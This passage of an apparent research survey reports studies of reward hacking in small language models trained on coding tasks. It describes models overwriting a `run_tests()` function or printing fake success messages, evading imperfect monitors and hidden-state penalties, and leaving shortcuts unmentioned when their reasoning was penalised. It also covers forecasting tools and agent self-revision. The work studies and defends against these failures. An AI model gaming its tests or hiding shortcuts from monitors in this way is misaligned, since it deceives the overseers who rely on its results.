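| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

This is a strong result because the comparison model had access to the outcomes. The scores also exclude runs whose outcomes were almost certain under the simulation, and including them would have made any forecaster look better. On the runs it covers, the formula scored within about 0.002 of the simulation.

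The most useful forecasts are for questions where the leading letter is wrong and the runner-up is right. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight votes per step, the right answer won 15.0% of runs on these questions, compared with a forecast of 15.3%. Increasing the votes to 32 per step lowered this to 11.8%, compared with a forecast of 11.1%.

The law also worked when questions shared a training run. In groups of 64 questions, the leading letter won 68% of the time, close to the forecast of 67%. When the same questions were trained alone, it won 83% of the time. The simulation also forecast which letters would become more common across the group, with a correlation of 0.97. Of the law's results, this comes closest to explaining why many questions can end up with the same answer.

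### Where the kernel law fails

The researchers specified 15 statistical tests before the relevant training runs. Nine passed, two failed and four were inconclusive. Both failures involved the simpler law without spillover. Three of the inconclusive tests checked whether the stated probabilities were accurate, not just better than the alternative. The forecasts for Llama-3.2-1B were somewhat too confident, and those for Qwen2.5-7B weren't confident enough.

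The formula covers only a race between two leading letters. A calculation before training flags runs in which a third letter may catch up. It flagged between 0.5% and 14% of runs, depending on the model and setting. Among flagged runs with three or more close letters, a third letter won 31 to 61% of the time. The simulation can handle these cases.

Forecasts of how long the race would take were less accurate. The kernel grows during training, so later steps have more effect than they do in the simulation. Llama-3.2-1B's answers settled in about half the forecast number of steps.

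A bigger limitation is that the law needs a list of possible answers. The model that derived 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0 had reasoned at length and could have written any number. The experiments also left out any penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers showed that including spillover improves the forecast, which is good evidence for the mechanism, but they didn't change the kernel of a real model to see whether a different letter would win.

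### A direction that rises with cheating

Researchers have looked for signs of a cheap edit in a model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while reading and writing. Wu and Tang (*When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, 2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems in April 2026. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing its tests. The models could also replace the test function, although the prompt never suggested it.

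The models' behavior went through three phases. In the first 10 steps, they often replaced the tests with new ones that their own programs failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems but rarely succeeded. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with a line that just printed a success message. The pattern appeared in both models with five different random seeds.

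Wu and Tang proposed that cheating returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each training step. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made cheating return sooner in both models. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which still solved fewer of them, went back to cheating. Knowing how scarce reward for honest solutions is therefore helps predict when a model will cheat, but not how it will rewrite the tests.

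They also looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents taking shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on topics other than programming. In one pair, a worker plans either to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, or to fix the underlying problem. The direction is the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of sentence, and a rollout's score is how far its hidden states lie along that direction.

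During training, the average score rose with the rate of cheating, but it stayed level in models that couldn't change the tests. Similar directions for deception and awareness of being evaluated followed cheating less closely.

Next they used the score to reduce the reward. If a rollout's score is z standard deviations above the average for its group, and z is positive, its reward is multiplied by

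1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a cheating rollout has a reward of 3.5 and z = 1, setting α to 1 lowers its reward to 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for a program that only compiles. Setting α to 2 lowers it to −1.62, and at that setting the formula makes the reward negative for any positive z. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate dropped from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. The weight has to pass a threshold, as with the penalty for missing width in the vessel.

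The table gives the percentage of test problems on which each model cheated when it could, and the percentage it solved when it couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could replace tests | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Same, with the direction removed during writing | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Same, with the reward reduced by the score | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
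| Couldn't replace tests | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

Removing the direction while the model writes tests more directly whether it causes the cheating, and most of the cheating remained. Wu and Tang suggest that the model learned to bypass the blocked direction. The direction is therefore a useful marker of cheating, but they haven't shown that it causes the cheating.

A penalty on hidden states could also teach the model to cheat without showing the marker. In the training run where Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, the model similarly left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. Wu and Tang found that the direction barely changed during ordinary training or training with replaceable tests, but they don't report the same comparison for models trained against the score.

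### A known loophole and imperfect monitors

Wu and Tang adapted their setup from a public benchmark built around Qwen3-4B, another small model. The model reads in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its program. If it writes its own function with that name, it overwrites the real one. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat this way in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run without an intervention, it learned to do so after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written.

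The benchmark's designers had built the loophole, so they knew which function the model might overwrite, but not what it would write there. Some replacements returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others tested only the simplest cases. The designers were surprised by how inventive such a small model was.

The designers compared several ways to prevent the cheating, with three runs for each. A monitor flagged suspicious answers, and the training program either subtracted 3 from their reward or left them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero, and leaving out flagged answers reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also programmed better than models trained without the loophole, which the designers couldn't explain.

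With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of the three runs with a penalty still learned to cheat. A caught cheat earned a reward of 0.5 and a missed one earned 3.5, so cheating earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary wrong answer. By this arithmetic, the penalty would have had to exceed 3.33 for cheating to earn less than a wrong answer.

A probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, did better even though it was right only about 80% of the time. The model didn't learn to cheat in any of the three runs that used the probe with a penalty. The probe may have detected something that comes before cheating, but the designers didn't establish this. They had also trained it on labeled examples of this particular cheat, so someone had to see the edit before the probe could be trained.

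In another approach, called inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable and remove the instruction afterward, hoping the model will cheat only when a prompt invites it. Results varied widely between runs, and some models still cheated almost every time.

### Forecasting when, but not which

A monitor or a shortcut score detects an edit already under way. This lets a developer stop the run or change the reward, but it doesn't predict the edit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the step at which at least half of a model's rollouts will be cheating.

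Their program simulates training without running the language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, cheat or do something else. It samples outcomes from these probabilities, then uses effects learned from earlier runs to update them for every problem. For example, a successful cheat on one problem may make cheating more likely on others.

The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. The forecast step was typically off by 11.3%. Estimating the step from five real runs of the same plan gave an error of 23.5%, because runs of the same plan can differ considerably.

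Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose four orders in which to present the training problems. Cheating became dominant 96.6% later, on average, with these orders than with four standard ones. It became dominant early with one of the standard orders, which ran from easy to hard, possibly because honest solutions become scarce toward the end. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding about scarce reward.

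How often a model cheated at the start poorly predicted how soon cheating took over. In some models that cheated more at first, it took longer. When the model could see a few example tests, most of the programs that passed only those tests were honest mistakes. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer but came to dominate.

The simulator groups all cheating into one category, so it can't predict which edit will appear. It also needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that recognizes the cheating. It is a good tool for a loophole that developers know about and can't easily close, but it can't help them anticipate an unknown one.

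### A correction step that pruned

A reasonable mechanism can also predict the wrong edit. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026) studies a system in which language models diagnose faults in Wi-Fi networks. Each diagnosis cites frames, short units of recorded traffic. The system reconciles several drafts into one, which raises its accuracy score from about 0.85 to 0.96.

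In November 2026, the researchers tested whether reconciliation produced this gain by connecting separate pieces of evidence. They reasoned that a good diagnosis should rest on one connected body of evidence. They linked two cited frames if they were next to each other in the recording or belonged to the same conversation between devices.

Suppose a draft cites 20 frames, with 9 in one connected group, 8 in another, and 3 loose. Bridging the two groups would raise the share of frames in the largest piece from 45% to 85%. Deleting the loose frames would raise it only to 53%, but it would reduce the number of pieces from five to two.

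In 200 comparisons, the share in the largest piece didn't change significantly. In one of the two system configurations tested, the share of loose frames fell from 14.9% to 6.9%. Reconciliation had removed evidence instead of connecting it. The comparison is indirect because the "before" version came from a similar system without reconciliation, not from the same drafts.

Nobody was optimizing for connection, and dropping irrelevant frames may be just what a good editor should do, so this isn't a cheap edit. But it shows why we should measure the form of an improvement, because someone who counted only the pieces in the example above might have concluded that the bridging theory was right.

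Henry and colleagues also asked whether connected evidence indicates a trustworthy diagnosis. In some tests, its correlation with accuracy was as high as 0.67. But on cases that human experts had labeled, larger recordings were easier to diagnose and also made the evidence look more connected. After the researchers accounted for recording size and the number of comparisons they had made, none of their measures of connection reliably predicted a correct diagnosis. Their sample was too small to rule out a weak effect.

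### When a diagnosis can direct a repair

Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, October 2026) studies systems that revise their own code or instructions after seeing a failure. It examines whether a revision repairs the failure that prompted it more often than it repairs other failures, and calls the difference directedness, D.

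In the paper's model, a share πₑ of the failures comes from each cause e that the editor can change, and a share π₀ comes from causes beyond its reach. The editor identifies a reachable cause with probability a, and otherwise picks cause e with probability qₑ. If every repair works and no edit fixes anything by accident, then

D = a [Σ πₑ(1 − πₑ) − π₀ Σ πₑqₑ].

The table shows what this gives when the editor identifies 80% of reachable causes and, where there are two, guesses evenly between them.

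| Causes of the failures | Directedness |
|---|---|
| Two reachable causes with 40% each, 20% beyond reach | 32 points |
| Two reachable causes with 1% each, 98% beyond reach | 0.8 points |
| One reachable cause behind every failure | 0 points |

In the second row, the diagnoses are as accurate as in the first, but hardly any failures have a cause the editor can change. In the last row, the revision repairs everything, so the failure that prompted it is no more likely to be repaired than any other. Low directedness therefore doesn't prove that a diagnosis was wrong.

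Records from a real system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, are consistent with low directedness. In this system, coding agents rewrite their own code after reading about a failed task. Of 145 revisions, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, while about 16 would have done so if the choice of task had made no difference.

Controlled experiments with a small model gave clearer results because the cause was known. One faulty instruction told the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. In five of six cases, the model identified the rounding as the cause, narrowed the instruction and fixed the problem. Another faulty instruction told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the test expected "5". In six of twelve cases, the model attributed the error to not following this instruction, although it had followed it exactly. None of the twelve revisions fixed the problem.

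A repair can also break more answers than it fixes. When the original instructions contained no planted faults, revisions fixed 52% of the failures shown to the reviser, compared with 27% of other failures. But out of 180 questions, they corrected about 10 wrong answers and made about 44 right ones wrong. Many of these new errors came from rewriting a line about the length and format of answers.

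The distinction between reachable and unreachable causes also applies to the nine cases. A developer can correct near-camera sampling in 3D reconstruction by scaling the gradient. The information mismatch in image translation is harder to reach, because an ordinary map doesn't show roof color.

### The nine cases on the four tests

In the table below, "yes" means an experiment or direct calculation supports the answer, and "partly" means the support covers only some of the edits. Each rating applies to the diagnosis named in its row, and another explanation of the same edit might rate higher.

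Some of the ratings for timing are debatable. Before training, designers could have checked a specification with the tests for weak postconditions, or a shaping reward with the theorem on potential-based shaping. But in the cases described earlier, they found the fault after the model or agent had exploited it, so these rows get "partly". The program repair row also gets "partly" because SimHack can forecast when a model will exploit a known loophole in its tests.

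| Cheap edit and diagnosis | Stated before the run? | Says which edit? | Removing the cause removes the edit? | Holds in new settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin lines in images: gradient localization | No | Yes: a thin bridge or an erased piece | Partly: lines look wider, but nobody measured them | Partly: less clear for trained networks |
| Small holes and thin links in parts: a check that barely responds to width | No | Partly: a narrow opening is enough, but the whole design may change | Partly: a stricter check closes narrow channels | Partly: links thicken where that adds stiffness |
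| Pictures hidden in translated images: information mismatch | No | Partly: hidden detail, but not its encoding | Doubtful: signs of hiding remain without a mismatch | Yes: faces and place names |
| False 3D geometry: near-camera sampling | No | Partly: its location, but not its shape | Partly: much of it disappears, but some floaters remain | Yes: four programs |
| Deleted code in program repair: features that too few tests cover | Partly: timing only, for a known loophole | Yes: deletion of a poorly tested feature | Yes: added tests eliminated the wrong patches | Partly: language models also use other edits |
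| Nearly empty proofs: weak specifications | Partly: a test was available | Partly: which wrong answers pass, but not which one the model picks | Unclear: filtering the tasks changed several things at once | Yes: Dafny and Lean |
| Robots and game agents: rewards that repeat without progress | Partly: a test was available | Partly: finds loops, but misses false signs of success | Yes: a higher threshold freed the Pokémon agent | Partly: shaping and novelty rewards only |
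| Locked-in answers under majority voting: early votes and spillover | Yes | Partly: the winning letter, but not a constant answer of 0 | Untested for spillover | Partly: three small models with one-letter answers |
| Changed format or wording: the easiest text that earns the reward | No: researchers expected long reasoning on hard problems | Partly: the easiest format | Partly: mentions of shortcuts held steady when the reasoning wasn't visible | Partly: six models, but a poor fit for majority voting |
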